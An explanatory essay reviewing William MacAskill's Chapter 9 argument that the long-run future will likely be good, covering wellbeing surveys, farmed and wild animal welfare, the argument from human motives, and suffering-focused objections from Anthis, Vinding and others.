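# William MacAskill on whether the long-run future will be good or bad

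## What MacAskill asks, and how well people and animals live now

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, of the University of Oxford, argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be among our chief moral priorities today. In Chapter 9 he asks whether the future, if humanity survives, will contain more good than bad. He is cautiously optimistic, mainly because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things for that reason. Before making this argument, he looks at how well people and animals live today.

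The answer matters because MacAskill wants people to work on preventing human extinction. The online textbook chapter *Population ethics* gives the usual reason, which is that extinction would prevent the wellbeing of all later generations, and that total may be astronomically large. This reason holds only if the total is positive. If future lives will be miserable on the whole, a larger future is worse, and concern for later generations is no reason to prevent extinction.

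Nobody knows how the future will go, so the question is about its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, worth −50. The expected value is 80 − 10 = 70. If the bad future is worth −500 instead, the expected value falls to −20, even though the good future is still four times as likely. Someone can therefore think the future will probably go well and still think its expected value is negative.

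Valuing an outcome requires a view of what new lives add to the world. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a new life with wellbeing *w* adds *w*. On a critical-level view, the same life adds *w* − *c*, where *c* is the critical level, the wellbeing a new life must exceed for its creation to make the world better. If *c* is 5, a life at 3 is good for the person who lives it, but creating it makes the world worse by 2. MacAskill gives some weight to several rival theories and arrives at a low but positive critical level. Michael Plant (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, considers this practically identical to the total view. He complains that the two chapters on ethics "felt too brief" and that MacAskill presents disputed premises to general readers as uncontroversial.

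MacAskill begins with two philosophers who thought the bad in life outweighs the good. Arthur Schopenhauer wrote in the nineteenth century that, given all the misery on earth, it would have been better if the planet had stayed as lifeless as the moon. David Benatar argued in 2006 that human lives are not worth starting. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped modern population ethics, was more hopeful, writing in 2011 that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good." In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen finds Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive, and points out that "might" is much weaker than "will".

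### Human lives

The most common measure of how well people's lives are going is the Cantril ladder. An interviewer asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and to say which step they are on. Grilo (2022), in *Global life satisfaction distribution*, combined the results for 142 countries with 95 percent of the world's population and got a mean of 5.14. MacAskill warns against reading a score just above the middle as a life just above neutral. People tend to judge themselves against those around them, so the ladder helps show who is better off than whom but gives little information about how well anyone is doing in absolute terms.

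Other surveys ask people whether they are happy. The World Values Survey offers four answers, from very happy to not at all happy, and in nearly every country most people choose one of the top two. This looks better for the optimist, but these answers have no fixed zero point either. People may also be poor judges of their own happiness, as the philosopher Daniel Haybron, whom MacAskill cites, has argued.

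Yes-or-no questions about feelings have a different problem, which is that they don't measure how strong the feelings were. Ed Diener and colleagues reported in 2018 that 74 percent of respondents had felt more positive than negative feelings the day before, and 18 percent more negative than positive. MacAskill leaves this result out of his main text and explains why in his notes. The researchers averaged the answers to two questions about good feelings (did you smile or laugh, did you feel much enjoyment) and subtracted the average of four about bad ones (worry, sadness, depression, anger). The resulting score doesn't reflect that reporting depression takes a good deal of misery, while laughing once in a day takes very little pleasure.

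None of this establishes the neutral point, the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. MacAskill had two small studies from which to estimate it. In Ghana and Kenya, researchers asked people at what point on the ladder life becomes worse than dying, and the average answer was about 0.6. A British study put the neutral point between 1 and 2.

He acknowledges that the British study is weak. It had 70 subjects by his count, and interviews with ten further people showed that some had misunderstood the question. About half of the respondents gave answers implying that no step on the ladder is below neutral, while a significant minority gave answers implying that life at step 0 is infinitely bad, so an average across the two groups describes neither.

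More studies have appeared since. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates. (They list 75 subjects for the British study and 70 for the African one, so MacAskill may have mixed up the two numbers.)

| What the researchers asked | Sample | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At what point life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
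| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Comparison of policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level one would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparison of policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
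| What level is minimally acceptable for an extra year of life | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The mean is 2.82, but the answers vary with the question. Questions about death, or about whether life is worth living, mostly produce answers between 0.5 and 2.5, while a question about the balance of satisfaction produces an answer above 5. People may well think their lives are worth continuing even when they are more dissatisfied than satisfied with them. Dupret and Plant doubt that all measures of wellbeing share one neutral point. If wellbeing consists in happiness, the natural neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale. If it consists in people's own judgment of their lives, they may get to decide where the neutral point is. Moving the neutral point from 5 to 2 raises the value of thirty more years at level 7 from 60 points to 150.

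MacAskill estimates that "something like 10 percent" of people have lives below neutral. About 5 percent of the world's population report a 0 or a 1 on the ladder, and a further 5 percent report a 2. If the neutral point lies between 1 and 2, as in the British study, the first group is at or below neutral and the second is at or above it, so 10 percent is the upper end of what the study supports. Grilo used a neutral point of 0.949 and got 6.37 percent. That is probably too high for his own assumption, since only people who answer 0 are below 0.949. The likely cause is his formula for each country's spread, which uses 0.95 where the standard formula uses 1.96 and so makes the spread about twice as wide as it should be.

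MacAskill's 10 percent is fairly consistent with the newer studies, if one trusts the questions about death. A neutral point of 2.82 puts only people at 0, 1 and 2 below it, while a neutral point of 5.30 puts about half of humanity below it. The very poor are close to the neutral point even on the mean figure. GiveWell's *New research on moral weights* (2019) describes the larger project that produced the Ghanaian and Kenyan result. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in extreme poverty, whose average score on the ladder was 2.8.

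Instead of using the ladder, the psychologist Matt Killingsworth and two colleagues asked people at random times of day what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if they could. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would still have the tea but would miss the experience of making it. According to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), which takes its account from the book, about 8,500 people took part, and on average they chose to skip about 40 percent of their waking hours.

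The blog's title overstates the result, which counts hours without measuring their intensity. An hour of mild boredom and an hour of agony each count as one skipped hour, and an hour of mild contentment counts as much as the best hour of a person's year. A 40 to 60 split could therefore belong to a life well above neutral or well below it.

MacAskill also worries that skipping may measure impatience. Someone who enjoys the drive to a theme park may still want to skip it because the park is better. He thinks this is irrational, since they reach the park either way and skipping only loses them a pleasant drive, but people could easily do it. He has two replies. First, in a smaller study, people looked back over their day, when there was nothing left to be impatient for, and skipped a similar share. Second, happier people skip less, whereas happy and unhappy people would skip equally often if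 skipping only ranked a person's experiences against each other. The first reply is a good reason to trust the method, but the second only rules out the extreme case in which impatience explains everything.

### Income

If growing richer makes people happier, most human lives should improve for as long as the world economy grows. Incomes have plenty of room to rise, since MacAskill's notes put the world's median income at $2,438 a year. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that growth does not make people happier. He found that richer people within a country are happier than poorer ones, but that the country's average happiness does not rise over time as incomes do. A natural explanation is that people care about how their income compares with their neighbours', which growth cannot improve for everyone. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data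 from many more countries. They found that the happiness gap between rich and poor countries is about as large as the gap between rich and poor people within a country would predict, and that happiness has tended to rise with growth.

The two sides still disagree, largely over what counts as a long-run trend. Easterlin, who defended his view again with Kelsey O'Connor in 2020, holds that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, but not over decades. MacAskill's optimism about the human trend depends on Stevenson and Wolfers being at least roughly right.

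Even then the effect is modest. The UK Government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) reviews estimates of how many points of life satisfaction go with each unit of the logarithm of income. Some estimates run as high as 1.96, but the paper treats 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust range for the lasting causal effect. In that range, doubling income adds 0.24 to 0.35 points on the ten-point scale. Four doublings, roughly the distance from the world's median income to the pay of a typical full-time worker in Britain, would add between 1 and 1.4 points. This would lift many people at step 1 or 2 over a neutral point of 2, but almost nobody from step 2 to a neutral point of 5.

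Evidence from people outside the modern economy complicates the simple view that more money makes people more satisfied with their lives. MacAskill cites a study in which rural Himba, seminomadic herders in southern Africa, scored higher on life satisfaction than a matched sample in the UK. The Himba may be better off, or they may be comparing themselves with other Himba. If they are comparing themselves with other Himba, the result is one more reason to distrust comparisons of scores between societies, including those on which Stevenson and Wolfers rely.

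### Farmed and wild animals

MacAskill is much less hopeful about farmed animals. According to his figures in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022), people kill 79 billion land vertebrates for food each year, including 69 billion chickens. About 25 billion chickens and 100 billion farmed fish are alive at any one time. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Official records show that American slaughter plants scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, and MacAskill infers that millions die this way each year worldwide. Farmed fish live crowded together, many die before slaughter, and suffocation is a common way of killing the rest. MacAskill knows of few experts who think these animals have good lives. One is the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, who thinks most chickens raised for meat have positive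 wellbeing. Jayson Lusk, who wrote a book on the subject with him, disagrees.

How much this takes away from the human total depends on how a chicken's interests compare with a person's. MacAskill weights animals by their number of neurons, as a rough proxy for their capacity for wellbeing. A chicken has about 200 million neurons and a human about 80 billion, so one person counts for as much as 400 chickens. By this measure, humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one. He concludes that farmed animals suffer terribly, but that their weighted interests are small compared with ours.

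The result depends almost entirely on how animals are weighted against people. If each animal counts as much as a person, farmed animals outweigh humans by about sixteen to one. The weighting also affects which animals matter most. In *Vertebrate neuron counts*, a supplementary report on the book's website, Fabiano (2023) found no neuron count for cattle, so he used the figure for the greater kudu, an antelope, which is 6.1 billion. Weighted by neurons, the world's 1.5 billion cattle count for more than its 25 billion chickens, which many people think have the worst lives of any animals on land.

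Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* reports no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, though it accepts neuron counts as one measure among several. An example from MacAskill himself may be the most damaging to the neuron-count approach. He writes in a note that if one included invertebrates and simply counted neurons, our attention should go entirely to nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. He leaves invertebrates out, which is reasonable if worms feel nothing, but neuron counts alone don't justify the exclusion.

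Wild animals greatly affect the total even with the weighting. Browning and Veit (2022) put the number of wild and farmed vertebrates at over 100,000 for every human, and nearly all of them are fish. MacAskill calculates that wild fish have seventeen times as many neurons as humanity. Fabiano gives fish 91.3 percent of all vertebrate neurons and humans 4 percent, which makes the ratio nearer twenty-three, though he warns that his numbers may differ from the printed book's. Both estimates are uncertain because they use a single species, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, with about 20 million neurons, as the average fish. But they would have to be too high by a factor of more than ten for humans to have more neurons than fish. If wild animals are included, then, whether the world today is good on balance depends mostly on how good or bad life is for small fish.

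MacAskill does not claim to know whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, and the economists Zach Groff and Yew-Kwang Ng, whom he cites, also leave the question open. A few fish live long, the common carp up to thirty-eight years, but most die soon after hatching. A life of a few days that ends in starvation or being eaten is hard to call good. Some studies have also found more of the stress hormone cortisol in wild animals than in domesticated ones. But nobody knows how much a larva feels, or how much an ordinary day of swimming and feeding is worth to an adult fish.

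In a note to this passage, MacAskill adds that his own population ethics has a consequence for wild animals. If something close to a critical-level view is right, the existence of most wild animals is a bad thing, even if their lives are good for them, because their lives are very unlikely to be good enough to exceed the critical level. Fewer wild animals would then be better. *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) discusses a related worry, that consequentialism permits or even requires us to reduce the number of wild animals if they have negative wellbeing. Some philosophers find this implausible enough to count against the theory. MacAskill's version is harder to accept because it applies even if the animals aren't suffering. A mouse that lives one contented year may fall short of any critical level set with human lives in mind, because it is a mouse and a year is short. One could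 set a lower level for mice, but would then have to explain why the level should vary by species, which MacAskill doesn't do in the note.

Parfit thought that we could decide what to do without settling whether history so far has been worth it, since the future might be very good even after a terrible past. The philosopher Simon Knutsson makes essentially the same point, and allows that history and present conditions give some evidence about the future. That evidence is probably fairly informative about human lives over the next few generations, if the surveys are roughly right and growth continues. Over a million years, the averages matter less than which beings will exist. Fish dominate the present total because the oceans are full of them, and the total includes billions of suffering chickens because people like cheap meat. Our descendants could give up farming animals or farm far more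 of them, and could settle other planets with or without wildlife. The reason behind the farms might last longer than any of these numbers. People who buy chicken want the meat and would mostly be content to have it without the suffering. MacAskill rests most of his optimism on facts of this sort about what people want.

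## The argument that people aim at good outcomes more than bad ones

There are far too many possible futures to value one at a time, so MacAskill writes in Chapter 9 that "we can make some progress by focusing on just two extreme scenarios." These are eutopia, his word for the best possible future, and anti-eutopia, his word for the worst.

MacAskill first concedes to pessimists that anti-eutopia would be much worse than eutopia would be good. Comparisons of extreme experiences support this. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, asks how many days of intense pleasure someone would trade for intense pain, and observes that the pain tends to seem larger. Evolution could explain why. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a second, to a predator or a fall, but no single meal or mating gains it as much, so selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the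 best pleasures. Minds that people design might be different, since this explanation only covers minds that evolved.

Goods other than wellbeing might narrow the gap. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said that some of these goods seem to have no opposite. Even if knowledge is good in itself, he finds it hard to see a false belief as bad in itself, and he can't think of a bad counterpart to complexity. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested injustice as an example on the other side. MacAskill is drawn to the idea of such goods but is sceptical that they exist, and his optimism doesn't depend on them.

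If eutopia and anti-eutopia were equally likely, then, their combined expected value would be negative. MacAskill needs eutopia to be much more likely, and he argues that it is because of what motivates agents. Agents spend their time, money and effort on what they value, which is mostly things that are good, at least for themselves, and sometimes for their families or for strangers. Good things can therefore exist simply because people want them, as hospitals exist because people want to get well. Bad things usually need a longer explanation, because hardly anyone wants them for their own sake. A patient, for example, accepts a painful operation in order to be cured. In the interview, MacAskill attributed most harm to self-interest, which has bad side effects, and to confusion, when people wrongly believe they are doing good. Very few agents, he said, "systematically pursue things that are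 bad because they are bad."

MacAskill argues that as technology gives people more power over the world, the world should come to look more like what they want. In his fairly ordinary story of how eutopia could come about, humanity gets through the dangers ahead, deliberates for a long time about what is best, and tries to produce it. In the matching story for anti-eutopia, everyone gets together and decides to make the worst possible world, which he finds very hard to believe. He thinks anti-eutopia would be more bad than eutopia would be good, but concludes that eutopia's greater likelihood outweighs this, and takes that as some evidence that the future's expected value is positive. He called this argument very powerful in the interview, although he had said earlier in it that the arguments on the question were all pretty weak as evidence.

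People who want good lives for themselves will tend to produce a fairly good world. To produce the best one, a eutopia, they must also work out what is best and care enough to pursue it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to doubt that today's wide agreement on goods such as health and wealth means they will. People's motives are therefore a weaker reason to expect eutopia than to expect more good than bad.

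### The comparison in numbers

Write *p*(E) and *V*(E) for the probability and value of eutopia, and *p*(A) and *V*(A) for those of anti-eutopia. The two extremes together contribute

*p*(E) × *V*(E) + *p*(A) × *V*(A)

to the expected value of the future. Since *V*(A) is negative, the sum is positive only if eutopia is more likely than anti-eutopia by a larger factor than anti-eutopia is worse.

To illustrate with invented figures, not MacAskill's, suppose eutopia has a 1 percent chance and a value of +100, and anti-eutopia has a 0.01 percent chance and a value of −1,000. Their combined expected value is 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. This favors the optimist because anti-eutopia is ten times as bad as eutopia is good, but eutopia is a hundred times as likely. If anti-eutopia's chance were 0.1 percent, the two would cancel exactly.

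These two futures have a combined probability of only 1.01 percent. If each of the others, which make up the remaining 98.99 percent, has a value of −1, they contribute −0.99 and the total falls to about −0.09. A value of −1 is only very slightly bad on this scale, but these futures are probable enough together to make the total negative. The total is zero if the other futures are worth about −0.91 each, and +1.89 if they are worth +1 each.

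An objector can therefore argue that terrible futures are likelier than MacAskill thinks, or that the ordinary ones are worse.

### People who want others to suffer

The obvious exceptions to the argument from motives are people who enjoy cruelty. MacAskill's paragraph on them borrows from Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), according to the notes to *What We Owe The Future*. The paper's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters of 1944 by piano wire and film it, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it over and over.

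Althaus and Baumann describe such people with four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, with little empathy or guilt) and sadism. Only sadists want other people's pain for its own sake. A ruler with the other three traits may kill millions, but as a means to power or glory. MacAskill says great harms usually come about this way. Even Hitler's cruelty mostly fits this pattern. The film shows that he enjoyed the deaths of a few enemies, but he murdered millions for the sake of an ideology.

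MacAskill's main answer is that people who want bad things for their own sake are rare. That is true, but the relevant figure is their share of power, not of the population. Althaus and Baumann note that people with malevolent traits are often obsessed with gaining power, and that these traits may even help them gain it. One sadist among a thousand people is a much bigger problem if the sadist rules the other 999 than if everyone controls an equal share of the resources.

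They acknowledge having limited evidence that such rulers damage the long-term future. Dead dictators cannot take personality tests, and historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extremist ideas may explain more of the harm than the rulers' character does. But they also name several people who rose to power in fairly autocratic regimes and governed comparatively well, including Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, which suggests that a ruler's personality matters when little else restrains him.

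The case that worries them most is a malevolent ruler with advanced technology, including AI that obeys him, and nobody left to stop him. MacAskill's story about anti-eutopia, in which everyone decides to make the worst possible world, is a poor guide to this case, because such a ruler needs nobody's agreement. He would probably also want comfort, admiration, a long life and many other things, and would spend much of what he had on those. But a future can be very bad without being the worst possible. Suppose the value of a future depends on how it divides its resources, with the same illustrative values of +100 for spending everything on the best things and −1,000 for spending everything on the worst. A future that divides its resources between the two is then negative overall if more than one-eleventh of them, about 9 percent, go to the worst. This follows from MacAskill's concession that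 the worst is much worse than the best is good.

Fanatics are a harder case than sadists. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders and call for excessive punishment, so their followers may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer terribly. The wrongdoers may include everyone who rejects the ideology. These followers are confused about what is good, as MacAskill could point out, but they intend their victims' suffering, so it isn't a side effect.

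The argument from motives requires that few people want bad things as ends, whether or not they see those things as bad. It isn't enough that few people pursue bad things *because they are bad*, since someone who wants sinners to burn forever wants it because he thinks it just. The long history of belief in deserved eternal punishment makes the stronger claim less secure.

In MacAskill's hopeful scenario, people deliberate for a long time before they act, which should correct many mistakes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the possibility that deliberation wouldn't correct fanaticism, since fanatics may endorse their values even after reflection. The comments on that post are more reassuring about people who merely want to conquer. They have no reason to inflict extreme suffering for its own sake, and would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. If most of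 those competing for control of the future are like this, MacAskill's claim about motives holds up fairly well.

### Harm that serves a purpose, and harm that nobody chose

Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, published his essay in June 2022, shortly before MacAskill's book came out. It lists arguments for and against human expansion having positive value, with replies to each. He had already seen what MacAskill's chapter covered, and thought it omitted many of the arguments that an earlier optimistic essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had also omitted. Anthony DiGiovanni had written a rebuttal to that earlier essay.

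One optimistic argument on the list, which Anthis calls "value through intent", is close to MacAskill's. Anthis replies that factory farming and wild animal suffering, which he considers two of the greatest harms on Earth today, are arguably unintended. This is some evidence that people want good more than bad, but also that their intentions affect outcomes less than the argument assumes.

The best answer to this is that side effects are harms that technology can remove. Nobody wants them for their own sake, so people will stop causing them once they can get what they want more cheaply without them. That is plausible for meat. Anthis lists other aims for which he thinks this answer may fail, among them war games, scientific experiments, revenge and the wish for a labour force in distant parts of the galaxy. These aims differ in whether they require suffering. A labour force that cannot suffer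 would serve most employers just as well, but someone who wants revenge on an enemy will not accept a substitute that feels nothing.

Threats are a further problem, and they don't require cruelty. In Anthis's example, someone threatens to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. The motive is ordinary greed, so the example is consistent with MacAskill's claim that people seldom want bad things for their own sake. But someone who makes a threat chooses suffering because it is so bad, whereas the suffering on farms is incidental. Threats are therefore one of the few ways self-interested agents might produce something close to the worst possible outcome.

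Anthis replies that threats may only rarely need to be carried out to have their effect, and that agents can commit in advance never to give in, which removes the reason for threatening them. Both replies hold as long as each side foresees what the other will do. But if one side has committed to carrying out its threats and the other to ignoring them, the suffering happens even though neither side wanted it. In the illustration, the optimist's advantage disappears if anti-eutopia becomes only ten times as likely, and nobody knows how often threats between very powerful agents would fail.

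The argument from motives also assumes that someone's motives determine what happens. Evolution filled the oceans with fish, which may feel pain, without anyone intending it. Anthis thinks similar pressures could act on AI systems that compete for resources. The systems best at spreading would become the most common, whether or not their existence was good for them. Competition can favour good traits too. Soldier ants sacrifice themselves for their colonies, and Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that selection will favour people who care about the long-term future. Anthis doubts that this helps much, because someone can care deeply about later generations and not at all about strangers alive at the same time. It is unclear how much such pressures will matter in the far future, but the more they do, the weaker MacAskill's argument is.

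MacAskill's best reply is that he expects most beings in the distant future to be agents, who reason, plan and make decisions. In the interview he distinguished them from patients, who are conscious but cannot control their circumstances. Nearly all the beings that have lived so far were patients. By his very rough estimate, fish account for 80 percent of all the years that vertebrates have lived, amphibians and reptiles for nearly all the rest, and humans for less than a thousandth of one percent. But he thinks things have gone well for agents, at least since the Industrial Revolution. The lives of future agents should be reasonably good because they will want good lives and be able to act on that.

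This is probably the most persuasive part of his case, since it relies on self-interest and doesn't require altruism. But it works only if the people in charge don't create large numbers of new moral patients. Wiblin added this condition himself when he said we would have to prohibit future forms of slavery. Anthis expects there to be many small artificial minds without political power, and if they are useful and easy to make, people have a self-interested reason to make them. Their makers might leave out the capacity to suffer wherever it serves no purpose, but nobody knows yet whether it would serve one. Wanting good things for themselves also doesn't determine how people will treat helpless beings who are useful to them.

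Anthis also scored the arguments and combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. He warns readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". The warning is apt because several of the arguments describe the same harms from different angles. He tries to avoid counting a harm twice by dividing it among the arguments it supports, but those divisions, like the scores, rest on intuition.

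### The futures in between

One online critic of the chapter accepts that people mostly aim at good things and that anti-eutopia is very unlikely, but objects that comparing the extremes leaves out the middle of the range, where agents direct few resources towards good or bad ends. Evolution goes on producing wild animals there, and the critic thinks their lives are bad on the whole. The critic expects this suffering to grow rather than shrink as people spread, because they would also spread concentrated energy and probably water, DNA and computation, from which more creatures that suffer could arise.

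MacAskill can reply that he claimed only to make some progress by looking at the extremes. The critic noticed that sentence only on rereading, and thinks the rest of the chapter leaves a stronger impression. Both have a point. MacAskill presents the comparison as partial evidence and draws a correspondingly modest conclusion. But the conclusion is about the expected value of the future as a whole, and the comparison supports it only if the futures in between don't reverse the result, as they do in the illustration when each is valued at −1.

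Human expansion on Earth has so far had the opposite effect to the one the critic predicts. As MacAskill said in the interview, there are far fewer wild animals than there used to be, because people have taken their place. But other planets may have no life to displace, so any wildlife that settlers bring with them or allow to evolve there would add to the total.

The argument from motives also applies to the futures in between, and more easily than to eutopia, because people can want comfortable and interesting lives, and get them, without deliberating for long about the good. MacAskill finds it very plausible that we will squander almost all of the value we could achieve, so he too expects that much of the probability may lie in these futures. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes some of them, in which civilisation lasts for millennia and nothing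 particularly bad happens, but we never leave the solar system, or wild animals go on suffering. Whether such a future is worth +1 or −1 depends largely on what life is like for the animals in it. MacAskill thinks that an ordinary day of swimming around is about neutral for a fish, and that the value of the whole history of life is close to zero compared with how good or bad experience could be.

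That last point is his best reply to the critic. If the best possible future is enormously better than anything in the middle, the middle hardly affects the expected value. With the same probabilities as in the illustration, but with eutopia worth +10,000 and anti-eutopia −100,000, the extremes contribute +90, and the other futures, at −1 each, together subtract less than 1. A civilisation that filled many galaxies with the happiest possible lives might well be better than an ordinary future by this much or more.

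But the same reply makes the conclusion depend on two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. It also assumes that the value of middling futures stays near zero while the extremes grow, which would be wrong if a mediocre civilisation could also spread across many galaxies and take its animals or artificial workers along. However large the numbers are, adding them up treats happiness and suffering as amounts on one scale, so enough happiness in one future makes up for any amount of torture in another.

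## Whether good lives can outweigh extreme suffering

MacAskill's conclusion depends on his claims about motives and on the moral premise that enough good can make up for very bad lives. Soon after the book came out, Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, objected in an essay that MacAskill never defends this premise. He later included the essay in the center's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

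Vinding asks us to imagine a huge civilisation in which most beings live well but a small minority suffers extremely and without relief. In a large enough civilisation, that minority may number in the trillions. He doubts that any amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for their suffering. MacAskill can't easily avoid this problem, because a future big enough to contain the happiness he hopes for would probably contain some such lives too.

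MacAskill replied that he does treat good and bad asymmetrically. He concedes that anti-eutopia is much worse than eutopia is good, and he writes in the chapter that the future needs considerably more good than bad to be positive. He had cut a longer discussion from a draft because it complicated the chapter without changing its conclusion. But he still assumes that some amount of good would be enough to outweigh the bad, which is what Vinding questions.

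The studies of wellbeing in the chapter don't settle this question either. The people who chose which hours of their day to skip were weighing their own ordinary experiences, not torture or the experiences of others. Someone may accept a painful year for the sake of a happy decade, but that doesn't entitle anyone to give the painful year to one person and the happy decade to another. Vinding also cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45 percent said they would not endure even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness. The survey is small, but it suggests that people disagree about extreme cases even when the suffering and the happiness would both be their own.

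### Creating happy lives and miserable ones

Many people who doubt the premise accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy life is not in itself good. MacAskill argues against this view in Chapter 8. He thinks any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering equally supports the claim that it is good to create a flourishing one.

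Vinding offers arguments that support only the first claim. One is that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, whereas nobody misses the happiness of a person who was never born. Another is that happiness may consist in being free from craving and disturbance, as Epicureans thought, in which case a perfectly contented life contains nothing bad but adds no further good to the world. When a reader objected that the first argument merely restates the asymmetry, Vinding answered that it rests on the more general idea that ethics is about solving problems. The argument does refute MacAskill's claim about "any argument", but someone who thinks joy is worth having for its own sake has no reason to accept the idea behind it.

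MacAskill also imagines some happy children going on to live rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that their existence makes the world at least a little better. Vinding points out that these children already exist. Most defenders of the asymmetry agree that it is good for existing children to go on living happily, and deny only that it was good to create them.

MacAskill also makes a more technical argument. Suppose that adding a child who gets migraines leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding a child who doesn't. The two resulting worlds must then be equally good, but the one with the healthier child is plainly better. Vinding replies that someone can agree that the healthier child is the better one to create and still think it would be better to create neither.

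Defenders of the asymmetry have another way out, which is to say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. Mogensen shows that this has a surprising consequence. Compare three worlds, where the numbers are people's lifetime wellbeing:

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
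| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

C seems better than B, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. A is not better than B, because B only adds two lives worth living to A. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life along with a happy one. Happy lives can therefore cancel the badness of miserable ones even if creating happy lives isn't good, and the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction would be an improvement, contrary to what many philosophers have assumed.

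This gives MacAskill little help because, by a similar argument, adding happy people can also cancel a benefit to people who exist anyway, so it is difficult to say that humanity's survival makes the world better. The first step also assumes that Csaba's gain makes up for Beom-seok's loss. That is easy to accept when Beom-seok drops from 1 to −1, but if he were tortured for life instead, the step would assume the premise that Vinding disputes.

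### How much happiness people ask for

MacAskill cites a survey as evidence that ordinary people don't accept the asymmetry. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found that participants thought adding a happy person to the world was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Vinding replies that other results in the same paper point the other way. On average, participants wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they considered a population better than none. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 100 happy people for each one who suffers.

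In a comment on Vinding's essay, one of the survey's authors said the effect of framing had surprised them more than anything else in the project, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study of this kind. In another pilot, 101 people rated creating one new person on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). They rated creating a happy person 4.4, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy person 1.4. These ratings come close to the procreation asymmetry, although the question resembles the one that produced symmetrical answers in the paper.

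More participants wouldn't solve this problem, since Caviola and colleagues already had 5,776 across nine experiments. Some answers are also hard to defend. Participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if doing so raised average happiness. In Bruers, Treich and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), one of two outside evaluators, Bruers, rates the paper highly, and the other is moderately favourable. But Bruers has little confidence in the symmetrical result, because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

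The survey is therefore poor evidence for any particular exchange rate between happy and unhappy lives, but better evidence that many people want more than one happy life for each unhappy one. The typical participant in the pilot still accepted that enough happy lives can make up for some unhappy ones, since even 100 to 1 is an exchange rate.

### A quadrillion lives

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates two possible disagreements, one about how much good it takes to make up for a given amount of bad, and the other about how much of each the future will contain. Suppose everyone expects the future to contain a quadrillion lives, of which 0.1 percent are extremely bad and the rest good. A trillion beings would then suffer terribly, over a hundred times the number of people alive today, while good lives would outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. In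 the table, a good life counts as +1 and a bad one as −1 before any extra weight.

| Moral view | Total, in trillions |
|---|---|
| Good and bad lives count equally | 999 − 1 = +998 |
| It takes 3 good lives to offset a bad one | 999 − 3 = +996 |
| It takes 100 good lives to offset a bad one | 999 − 100 = +899 |
| It takes 1,000 good lives to offset a bad one | 999 − 1,000 = −1 |
| Bad lives count, and good lives add nothing | −1 |
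| No number of good lives can offset an extremely bad one | Negative, however many good lives there are |

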